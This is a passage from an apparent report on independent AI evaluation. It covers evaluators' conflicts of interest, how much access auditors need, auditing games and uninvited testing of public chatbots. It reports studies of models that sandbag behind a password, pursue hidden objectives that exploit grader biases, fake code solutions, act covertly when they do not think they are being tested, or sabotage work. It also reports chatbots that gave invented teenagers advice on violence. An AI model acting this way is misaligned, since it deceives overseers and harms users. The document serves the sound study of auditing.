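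The standard's text supports Bak-Coleman on the checklist but less so on the standard as a whole, because the general duty in section 2.4 is broad enough to cover a job offer. That duty seems to have worked in the Anthropic case. METR answered "No" on the checklist but reported the job talks in the disclosures section of its assessment, which is Bak-Coleman's source for them. METR had also announced Cunningham's move in its progress report, but someone who read only the *Frontier Risk Report* and its checklist wouldn't have known about it. Disclosure lets readers discount a finding, but the evaluator still has a reason to please a future employer unless they step aside from the evaluation.

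Bak-Coleman is also right that section 2.2 covers control by the company under examination but not by its competitors. Under that clause alone, OpenAI could control the evaluator that examines Anthropic. The standard does require the evaluator to disclose any shares a competitor holds in it, so Goodfire would have to report Anthropic's stake if Anthropic still holds it. American heart specialists follow a stricter rule when they write treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations. In its letter, the Forum partly addresses the problem by objecting to ownership by any frontier AI company, though a small investment like Anthropic's may not amount to ownership.

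Bak-Coleman illustrates the other gaps with a hypothetical case. A brother and sister start an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation, which their father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. He also fears that he won't be invited back if his report is critical, so he writes a favourable one. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in the checklist would catch any of these conflicts. An honest evaluator would presumably disclose most of them under section 2.4, but a checklist is supposed to help when people don't recognise their own conflicts or would rather not mention them.

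The family is a caricature, but evaluators' actual policies have similar gaps. Transluce excludes people from an evaluation if they, their spouse or a dependant have a significant financial interest in the developer, but not if their sister does. Its donation figures count only people who worked for an AI developer when they gave the money, so they would exclude a retired founder or an outside investor with a large shareholding. This supports Bak-Coleman's complaint about donors with undisclosed stakes, even though Transluce discloses more than most organisations.

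Finally, he argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with companies using the prospect of future access to influence current evaluations. This is true of any code that only evaluators adopt, because companies decide which evaluators get access. The September letter at least asks the companies themselves to admit several evaluators and protect them from interference. How far companies have agreed to this depends on the terms of each embedding agreement.

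### Who pays the evaluators

Evaluators disagree about whether to take the companies' money at all.

| Evaluator | Fees for evaluations | Other support from AI companies or their staff | Conflicts among its own people |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | None | Free use of models; no donations from employees of frontier companies | Reduces them where possible and discloses the rest |
| Transluce | Allowed if disclosed, but none by November 2026 | Employees' donations and free computing, both disclosed | Excludes anyone with a significant financial interest |
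| SecureBio | Costs only, from some companies | No control in return for support | Discloses them |
| Apollo Research | Fair market rate | No grants or investments outside its contracts | Excludes anyone with a financial interest |

Apollo Research, which worked with OpenAI on the reward-seeking experiments, argues for charging fees in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It wants evaluation to develop like older auditing industries, in which auditors charge for their work. Fees also provide steady, predictable income, which lets an evaluator hire and keep staff.

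By refusing company money, METR avoids the most direct financial pressure but becomes more dependent on donors. In late 2025 it told them that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in the following year. Barnes explains that the work is expensive because METR has to hire people who could otherwise work at the leading companies, which pay extremely well. At the time of her post, METR was open to donations from the companies' employees, provided that they weren't senior decision-makers and that such gifts stayed below half of its funding. It has since stopped accepting them. Its current supporters include The Audacious Project, several foundations and the AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from the European AI Office.

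METR has stricter rules than Apollo about whose money it takes, but the number of funders also matters. A commercial auditor with 100 clients of equal size loses only 1% of its income if an angry client leaves, so it can be blunt. An evaluator of frontier models has only a handful of possible clients, so losing one would hurt it much more. A fee that would be harmless in ordinary product testing may therefore put this evaluator's independence at risk.

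Some safeguards work even when the company being evaluated pays the evaluator. UMass Chan Medical School charges companies to assess clinical AI tools. According to its *Independence and Safeguards*, it fixes the test cases, expected answers and scoring rules before its assessors see any of the system's outputs, so they can't quietly lower the pass mark for a paying customer. This works well when an assessment produces scores, but it would help less with a question such as how much AI is speeding up a company's research, where METR found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

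### The dispute over effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement that encourages people to work out how they can do the most good, and many of its members think advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to Bak-Coleman, money from the movement built up much of the network that most Forum members belong to. He gives the example of Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, a member of the Forum. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, ran the AI programme at the philanthropic adviser Longview and co-founded a forecasting institute that the movement also funded. METR lists pooled funds from Longview among its supporters.

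In September 2026, companies and Washington officials were debating who should examine the most advanced AI systems. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluation groups too close to the leading companies. Critics singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism and to the companies. A leader of METR's investigation into an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended and that it takes no money from frontier companies.

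METR has written that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for accountants, because an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. AI companies and safety officials answer that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at these companies are well suited to evaluate their models. That experience can help, since an evaluator who has never seen how a company trains its models may not know what to ask for. But a small field would also justify stricter disclosure, because readers can't assume that an evaluator has no ties to the company.

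The two biases METR is accused of would lead to opposite errors. Friendship with a company's staff would make an evaluator lenient, while a belief that AI might end humanity would make it quick to see danger. Bak-Coleman's evidence can't show which bias is stronger, because he maps connections and doesn't compare the findings of connected and unconnected evaluators. He says his argument is about structure and public trust rather than anyone's intentions. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity with oil money paid the examiners. The comparison is a little unfair to donors who give because they worry about AI, but such a donor may also own shares that would fall after a bad report.

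Such a close community is more likely to affect which questions evaluators choose. People who share funders, training and an office may well worry about the same risks, such as biological weapons or loss of control over AI, and overlook the same ones. In its letter, the Forum asks companies to bring in organisations with different viewpoints and expertise, and it has some members from outside the network. Bak-Coleman names the Center for Democracy and Technology, which works on civil rights and privacy, as an exception.

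### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

None of these disputes includes experimental evidence on AI evaluators. The best causal evidence on whether an auditor's independence changes its findings comes from factories in the western Indian state of Gujarat. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's environmental regulator. The state already required many industrial plants to have outside auditors measure their pollution, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

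The researchers took 473 plants and randomly put 233 of them under new rules for two years. The others kept the old system. For plants under the new rules:

1. The researchers assigned auditors at random, so a plant could no longer pick a lenient one.
2. A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee.
3. Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and repeated some of the measurements.
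4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeated ones.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine dust and soot from chimneys), when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where accurate readings would not have clustered. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit.

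Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution, by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts. The regulator had the power to punish or close a plant, and honest reports gave it information it could act on.

Plants were assigned at random, so pre-existing differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain these results. But the experiment tested the changes as a package, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed. Central payment alone might have achieved little if plants could still choose their auditors.

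AI companies select the outsiders who assess them, as the Federation of American Scientists points out in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). Companies did the same under the old system in Gujarat, and the experiment there suggests that this is dangerous even when the auditors are qualified and the law requires the audit. It also suggests looking beyond the auditor's fee. METR already charges no fee, but it still needs the company's invitation, which random assignment would make unnecessary. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published in Tech Policy Press, proposes a common fund that AI companies pay into, which would copy only the central payment from the Gujarat experiment.

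Repeating some of the tests may be the easiest part to adopt, because it doesn't require anyone to give up choosing evaluators. Suppose an evaluator reports 50 test results and has shaded 5 of them in the company's favour. If a second team repeats 10 of the 50 at random, the chance that it picks at least one of the shaded results is

1 − (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) / (50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46) ≈ 69%.

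An evaluator who faces those odds has good reason to report honestly. The calculation assumes that the second team tests the same version of the model and that an honest repeat gives nearly the same answer. Neither is certain with AI, because developers change their models often and the same question can produce different answers. A chimney reading can also be compared with a legal limit, whereas much of an AI evaluator's report may be judgement, which a second team could dispute without showing that anyone had been dishonest.

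Auditors in Gujarat were inventing or altering readings on a large scale, whereas critics of METR and Transluce have produced no evidence of anything similar. If evaluators are only slightly too lenient, better incentives would improve their judgements less than they improved the reports in Gujarat. Honest reports might also change companies' behaviour less where no regulator can act on them.

Random assignment needs a reasonable number of auditors who can do the same job. Few organisations can assess a frontier developer, and if most of them share donors and former colleagues, choosing one at random doesn't remove those ties. Random assignment would suit ordinary deployed systems better. Thousands of shops, banks and employers run chatbots and screening tools, and many firms could learn to examine them. Two auditors would also apply much the same standard when checking, for example, a chatbot's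 answers against a shop's refund policy.

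## How much access an auditor needs

An auditor can check a chatbot's answers against a shop's refund policy without knowing how the model works. But finding the main fault in the refund chatbot required access to the conversation records as well as the chat window. To learn whether a model conceals dangerous abilities, an evaluator may also need to read its reasoning, retrain it or measure its internal activity. Companies rarely allow all of this, so it matters how much each kind of access improves an audit.

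### What a company can open up

A language model writes its reply in small pieces, usually words or parts of words. For each piece, it passes the text through a stack of layers. Each layer turns one long list of numbers, called activations, into another. The model uses the last list to calculate a probability for every possible next piece, and the software picks one. A chat user sees only the chosen pieces, but a company can give an evaluator much more.

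| Access | What the evaluator can do with it |
|---|---|
| Replies only | Ask questions and judge the answers |
| Word probabilities | See how close the model came to answering differently |
| Chain of thought | Read the reasoning before an answer, for instance to tell refusal from inability |
| Versions without safeguards | Test what the model can do when it doesn't refuse and no filter steps in |
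| Fine-tuning | Train the model further to bring out abilities that questions don't reveal |
| Activations and weights | Look for signs of deception inside the model, or change its internal state and watch the effect |
| Training data, logs and documents | Find out what the model learned from, how people use it and what the company's own tests found |
| Staff | Ask about whatever the documents leave out |

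Even slightly more access can save an evaluator a lot of work. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise begins its answer with "Sure". An evaluator who sees only replies must ask about 3,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing a "Sure" at least once. An evaluator who also sees the probability of each possible first word could read the 0.1% chance of "Sure" from a single attempt.

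*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats access to the model, information about it and time as separate things that a company can grant or withhold. It divides access to the model into black-box, grey-box (a limited view of the internals, or permission to fine-tune) and white-box. It counts chain of thought and versions without safeguards as black-box, because the evaluator still sees only what the model writes. "Black-box" can therefore describe the access of a member of the public using a chat window or of an evaluator with an unfiltered model and all its reasoning, so readers can't learn much from an audit report that uses the word without further detail.

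Time is often the tightest limit. Outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. That is enough to run existing tests and find obvious problems, but usually not to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Query caps also limit an audit, because an evaluator who can ask only a few hundred questions can't measure rare failures.

More access of one kind can partly make up for limits of another. Word probabilities, for example, help an evaluator who is short of time because each query yields more information. But an evaluator with three days can make little use of a thousand pages of internal documents. Charnock and colleagues also think some gaps are impossible to make up for. Even with all the training data, an evaluator who can only ask the model questions would struggle to find a backdoor, a secret trigger that makes a model misbehave.

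### Access Levels and the European code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet the AI Act's requirements for their models. Developers who sign it promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't list what this includes. Developers can meet any of three standards: best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues propose an Access Level for each standard.

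| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Replies, chain of thought, versions from different stages of training, safeguards switched off | The system's instructions and tools, topics in the training data, safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, word probabilities and the filters' responses | Also the methods of internal tests and more of the system's settings | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
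| AL3 | Also full access to activations and to the filters themselves | Also the make-up of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

They suggest AL1 for a minor update, AL2 for a large jump in ability, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the result. They think developers could already offer AL2 without serious security risks.

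Charnock and colleagues matched the levels to the standards based on their own reading of the code, and they warn that following best practice may not be enough to comply. The industry was far behind these levels. Evaluators had a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which falls well short of even the lowest level. As for AL3, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private.

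### The argument that black-box access is not enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, published by Stephen Casper and colleagues in 2024, is the best-known case for deeper access. They argued that evaluators can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and choose them based on their own assumptions. Evaluators who see only outputs may also misjudge why a model behaved as it did. They therefore called for white-box access and information about how the developer built the model. Others at the time treated black-box access as the necessary minimum, a position that doesn't rule out deeper access.

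Since then, models have become better at recognising tests, which gives auditors a new reason to seek deeper access. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, points out that a deceptive model could behave well whenever it recognises a test. Reading the chain of thought helps only if the model writes down its suspicion. When Anthropic examined the activations of Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs of unspoken suspicion at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for suspicion written in the reasoning text.

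Reading a model's reasoning also can't show whether its suspicion that it is being tested changes what it does. To find out, Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When they removed passages about being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. An evaluator with ordinary access couldn't have run this experiment.

Apollo Research sells evaluations and would benefit from better access, so its conclusion that evaluators need all of this is unsurprising. Its most persuasive proposal is that if a company's own safety tests rely on a kind of access, outside evaluators should get the equivalent unless the company can show that they don't need it. A company that considers activations necessary for its own tests can't easily argue that outsiders would learn nothing from them.

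### Audits with a known answer

In an ordinary audit, nobody knows in advance what there is to find, so a clean report may mean that the model is sound or that the audit was poor. Researchers can tell the difference by planting a fault in a model and testing whether people who haven't been told what it is can find it.

The best-known of these auditing games took place in 2025. Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a model on invented documents about 52 biases in the automated graders that developers use in training. According to these documents, graders give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, numbers with unnecessary decimal places and answers that end with a film recommendation. The researchers then trained the model to exploit these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Its hidden objective was to get high scores from the grader, whether or not this helped the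 user.

Four teams investigated the model, and three found its hidden objective. Those three had access to the weights and training data, while the team that failed could only query the model. This is evidence that deeper access helps, but only one team lacked that access, and it may have been unlucky or less skilled. The training data was also unusually helpful because it included documents that described the biases. A real company is unlikely to have documents that explain its model's hidden objective.

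With query access, the original researchers sometimes got the model to reveal what it was trained to hide by having it write the user's next message (1.2% of attempts) or finish a sentence about "the assistant" (11.4%). Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public, and trained it harder not to reveal such information. Both methods failed almost completely on the new model.

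They also looked inside the model and found a feature, a recurring pattern of activations, that became active when the model exploited a bias. It responded to both out-of-place film tips and needless decimals, which suggests one mechanism produced both. But it also responded to chemistry and other technical text. The researchers already knew the secret and didn't run a new game with teams, so they couldn't say whether an auditor would have understood what the feature meant.

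A later game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), was much harder. It was about sandbagging, in which models hide their abilities in tests. The AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic were involved in the work. One team prepared five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the team gave them odd habits, such as using double negatives, to confuse the investigators.

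In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models. Their deception detectors, which read the activations, correctly flagged one sandbagger, but the double negatives also set them off. In the second phase, the investigators had another 80 hours and permission to train the models. They caught the sandbagger they had missed but still classified only two of the five models correctly.

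Fine-tuning was still useful, because training on a single correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. But an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can help someone build a weapon mainly needs to measure its true ability, and often doesn't need to know whether the model was hiding it. This result could be too optimistic, because sandbagging deliberately trained with a password may be easier to undo than sandbagging that arises by itself.

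When a model doesn't hide its fault, simpler methods may be enough. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, but not to evade audits. An automated tester produced about 2,100 transcripts of conversations with each of these models and with each of two harmless ones. A researcher who read the most suspicious transcripts identified all five models correctly within two hours. The tester's own summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur, because averaging hid clear evidence in single transcripts. This was an internal audit, and the researcher plays much the same role in Anthropic's real audits, so an outsider might have needed longer.

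These games involve few models and few people. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) studied more models and ran more investigations by replacing the human investigators with an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. They built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation.

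With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the model's internals. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the model under investigation to continue. Tools that read or changed activations raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but slightly lowered it on those with the strongest training against confession. On the hardest group, no tool added more than 2.1 percentage points.

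The agent often had the right evidence but failed to use it. One model faked solutions to programming problems by writing code that worked only for the known test cases. Its activations pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the fault. A better investigator might gain more from the same tools. The earlier *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) found that an agent with chat, data and interpretability tools solved the Marks game 13% of the time, and combining many agents' findings raised this to 42%.

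The best tool in *AuditBench* let the agent bypass the chat format and have the model continue raw text. The public usually can't do this, so the result doesn't mean that a customer's access is enough. Allowing it would be a small concession for a company, since it wouldn't have to reveal any activations.

### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how far one of these resources can replace another. In their experiments, a small neural network called a probe does the auditor's job. They trained probes on cases with known answers and tested them on new cases, while varying three things together:

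- access, from the model's output alone to its layers, starting with the one nearest the output
- data, meaning the number of queries or transcripts
- computing power, meaning the size of the probe

Every combination was run 64 times. If a probe with a lot of access but little data did as well as one with little access but a lot of data, an auditor could in principle accept either.

#### Estimating unfair treatment

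The first task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups:

gap = |share of group A that the model approves − share of group B that it approves|

In one study, researchers trained 1,650 small yes-or-no models on artificial data, with gaps of many sizes. When the probe was large enough, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access by only 0.01 to 0.03.

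The gap in approval rates between two groups depends only on the model's decisions. If a model approves half of each group and an auditor compares *n* people from each, the typical error in the measured gap is √(0.5/*n*), which is 0.10 with 50 people per group and 0.01 with 5,000. An auditor of a hiring tool should therefore usually ask for more queries before asking for activations.

#### Catching a dishonest developer

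For the other two tasks, the researchers measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest reply. With three lies and three honest replies, there are nine possible pairs, and a detector that ranks eight of them correctly scores 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

In the second task, the developer sometimes cheated. For example, a lender whose model rejected an applicant might instead show the auditor the model's approval of a similar person. The researchers built 1,500 small models and made substitutions of this kind, choosing cases in which the model was about equally confident.

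A probe given only the model's yes-or-no answers stayed at about 0.50, however much data or computing power it had. Adding the model's numerical score raised that figure by 0.08 on average across the different amounts of data and computing power, and adding the layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it still contained details of the applicant that later layers had lost. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

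An auditor who sees only decisions can't assume that they are the real ones. Even with full access, the average was only about 0.7. An auditor who can run the model directly, or send queries that the company can't tell apart from a customer's, will often be better protected than one who relies on a clever detector.

#### Detecting lies

The third task used four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. The models were instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and a user then asked whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probe had access to the question and the reply but not the instructions.

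| Transcripts for training the probe | No layers | One layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

On average, access to one layer and 100 transcripts gave slightly better results than 3,000 transcripts without a layer. Each further layer added 0.01 or less to the score, so a company could keep most of the model closed without lowering the score on this test much. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

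The averages combine very different results across models. The probe reached 0.91 on Google's Gemma from the reply text alone but only 0.78 on Mistral's model, so full access added much more on Mistral's. Extra data could also make up for missing layers there. A rule that set one level of access for all models would require too much access from some companies or too little from others.

The probes did far worse on kinds of lie they hadn't been trained on. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new kind, a model changed its usual answer because it was under pressure to prevent harm, and on two models the probes detected this no better than guessing. More training data often made performance on new kinds slightly worse, and for some kinds so did more access. The probes had apparently learned details of one situation instead of general signs of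 lying.

#### What the experiments can show about real audits

Two of the three tasks used tiny models with five inputs and three hidden layers. The probes were also trained on more than 1,000 similar models with known answers, and an auditor of a frontier model has nothing comparable. The exact numbers therefore don't carry over to real audits, though the reasons behind them often do. For example, an auditor can also work out the approval rates of a large bank's model from its decisions, and a bare "yes" is just as easy to swap.

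The lies came from large models, but those models had been instructed to lie. A probe may partly detect the instruction to deceive, which would not help catch a model that deceives for some other reason. The fall to 0.67 gives a concrete reason for this concern. An evaluator who reports that a lie detector found nothing should also say which kinds of lies it has caught before.

Even a detector that scores 0.98 can raise more false alarms than correct ones when lies are rare. It might catch 90% of lies and wrongly flag 5% of honest replies. If 100 of 10,000 replies are lies, it would raise 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones. An auditor could still use it to decide which transcripts to read, but an alarm wouldn't prove that a reply was a lie.

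Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules on audits should specify access, data and computing power together, depending on the question the audit is meant to answer. In the manipulation task, no amount of data replaced access, so the three are not freely exchangeable. Where they are exchangeable, a company that refuses to reveal activations can offer more queries or more transcripts instead.

### Why companies refuse

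Companies give three main reasons for refusing access: trade secrets, privacy and theft. An evaluator who learns how a developer selects its training data has information that competitors would pay for, and may later work for one of them. Conversation records contain users' health problems, quarrels and business plans. Anyone who steals the model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards.

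Fears that outside access will leak a model or its secrets have some basis. In 2023, Meta gave approved researchers a model called LLaMA, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Even modest access can reveal secrets. Researchers have used the word probabilities from a commercial model to work out parts of its design.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, tried to make such fears more specific. They work with the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank on defence and security, and consulted 39 experts, including some from AI companies. Their access-risk matrix rates how much each kind of access would help with each kind of harm. "High" means that the harm would be much harder to cause without that access. Some of the ratings are as follows:

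| What the evaluator gets | Theft of the model | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies, reasoning and word probabilities | Medium | Not rated | High | Low |
| Permission to read the internals | High | Not rated | Medium | High |
| Permission to change the internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not rated | Medium | Low | High |
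| Results of internal tests | Not rated | Low | Medium | High |

Deeper access doesn't increase every risk in the matrix. Access to replies alone, which millions of customers already have, has a higher risk rating for bypassing safeguards than read access to the model's internals. The main danger of read access is that someone might steal or leak the internals, and a company can guard against that without refusing access.

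Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative. The ratings are based on research, public incidents and expert judgement, and some of the threats are hypothetical. Google, one of the companies that decide how much access to give, helped pay for the report, but the report argues for safeguards and against a blanket restriction.

### Access without handing over the model

Most proposals for secure access keep the model where it is and let the evaluator work on it there. Under "structured access", the evaluator sends instructions through a controlled interface, and the developer's computers carry them out and return only the results. This lets the evaluator fine-tune a model or measure its activations without holding the weights. For very sensitive material, the evaluator can visit a reading room at the company and leave all devices outside.

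Goyal and colleagues' lie detector shows that a developer might need to share very little data with an evaluator. It uses activations from one layer, averaged over the whole reply and compressed to 256 numbers. A developer could run the detector itself and return only a suspicion score for each reply. But the evaluator would then have to trust that the developer used the right model and the right replies, which is the problem the manipulation task was about.

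A secure enclave could let an evaluator run tests on a developer's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. It is a sealed-off part of a computer that protects the data and programs inside it, even from the machine's owner, and can certify which program it ran. Zero-knowledge proofs let a company mathematically prove a statement about its model without revealing the model. According to Charnock and colleagues, such tools still need to become more efficient for large computations and easier to operate before anyone can rely on them at scale.

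Ordinary security measures are already available. Hurel and colleagues recommend accounts that expire automatically, hardware login keys, access limited to what the task requires, and contracts that require evaluators to destroy data afterwards. To protect privacy, a company can remove names from conversation records or let evaluators query the records without copying them. These measures take staff time on both sides, and a small evaluator may find it hard to meet a large company's security standards.

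Some of the measures could also weaken the audit. Hurel and colleagues suggest that developers log evaluators' sessions and review patterns in their queries, which would help detect theft. But a developer that reads every query also learns the evaluator's tests. If it then trains the next model on similar questions, the tests become much less useful as an independent check. The two sides could agree that only a separate security team may read the logs and that nobody may use them for training.

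## Testing deployed systems without the company's permission

Anyone can open an account with a public chatbot, ask it questions and publish the answers. The company has no say in the subject, method or conclusions, and it can't tune its model to the evaluator's questions if it doesn't know which account is the evaluator's. But the evaluator gets no more access than any other customer, so all the limits of black-box evidence apply.

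### How outsiders test a public product

A test account lets a researcher appear as a particular kind of customer, such as a 13-year-old in Ireland. A scripted persona adds a history and a problem, which the researcher or a second AI model acts out over many messages. Testers often send the same questions in several languages and on several dates, because a chatbot's answers vary and companies change their products without notice. Experts then grade the replies, ideally without knowing which product they came from.

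A tester could have reported the same broken kettle to the retailer's refund chatbot several times, sometimes giving the date of purchase first and sometimes the defect. The tester would probably have noticed that the answers differed, but couldn't have learned how many customers got the wrong answer.

Invited evaluators often test a model before its release, or through the programming interface (API) that developers sell to other businesses. The public uses the model inside an app that adds the company's instructions and filters, often in a free version with default settings. Uninvited testers can examine that app directly and compare competing companies' products in the same week, including those of companies that never invite evaluators.

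### News answers in 14 languages

Public broadcasters ran one of the largest tests of this kind. For the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with 22 media organisations in 18 countries. They tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity:

1. The organisers chose 30 questions from what audiences actually search for, such as "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" They ignored how hard each question was.
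2. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each organisation put the questions to all four assistants, in its own language and in a new chat each time. It asked them to use its own reporting where possible.
3. A total of 271 journalists rated the replies without knowing which assistant had written them. They looked at accuracy, sources, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and opinions that the assistant had added.
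4. Project teams checked every problem that a journalist had rated as significant.

The Finnish broadcaster Yle ran the test in both Finnish and Swedish, so there were 23 × 30 × 4 = 2,760 possible replies. The journalists graded 2,709 and found at least one significant problem in 45% of these and a problem of some kind in 81%.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant problem with sources | Significantly inaccurate |
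|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini did worst overall but had the lowest share of significantly inaccurate replies. Its poor result came mainly from its sourcing, and the graders counted a reply with no direct source as a significant problem. In one reply, Gemini presented a satirical Radio France segment as fact and linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of the information. Readers who want to check answers have good reason to avoid such an assistant, though those who only want the facts might have done slightly better with it than with the others.

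Several design choices affect the headline figure, not all in the same direction. The organisers had to fix the questions well in advance, so the questions probably covered less breaking news, which is difficult for assistants. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks for the test. Both choices probably made the assistants look better than they would in ordinary use. But few people begin a question by asking for one broadcaster's reporting, as the test did, and this request may have caused some of the problems with sources.

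The journalists who did the grading also had a stake in the result, because their employers compete with AI assistants for audiences and want more control over how AI companies use their content. Hiding the assistants' names prevented the journalists from favouring one assistant, but not from being too strict with all four. Grading search results or human-written summaries in the same way would have shown how much of the 45% was due to strict grading.

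The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* reports that Reuters contacted the companies for comment. The EBU invited the companies to a formal dialogue about standards and published a list of the errors it had found, with advice on fixing them. The BBC's part of the test showed some signs of progress, as 37% of replies had a significant problem, down from 51% in a similar BBC study published in February 2025.

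The EBU said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis (EBU, 2025). In July 2026, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, 2026) still cited the 45% figure. The products tested had changed by then, and OpenAI had changed ChatGPT's default model before the study came out.

A newer test suggests that chatbots handle some news questions well. In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR, which had taken part in the EBU study, published a test with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. They put 30 questions based on propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The false stories came from China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against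 foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked them and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. These results are compatible with the EBU's findings, since a chatbot can reject a false story and still cite the wrong source for a true one.

### Accounts presented as teenagers'

In March 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN published a test of whether chatbots would help teenagers plan violence. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that they opened accounts for two invented 13-year-olds, in the United States and Ireland, and used ten popular platforms. The testers asked about school attacks, assassinations and bombings. Perplexity and Meta AI helped in almost every exchange, and Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, encouraged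 violence in seven cases. Newser's *Chatbots Thought They Were Teens, Encouraged Violence* (2026) reports that eight of the ten platforms gave detailed advice on targets and weapons more than half the time.

The test produced just over 700 replies, or about 70 per platform. That is enough to distinguish a platform that nearly always helps from one that rarely does, but not to rank platforms with similar scores. The percentages also depend on the testers' questions, so they don't measure how often real teenagers get such help. A tester would also have to send the same messages from an adult's account to find out whether a user's age affects a platform's replies.

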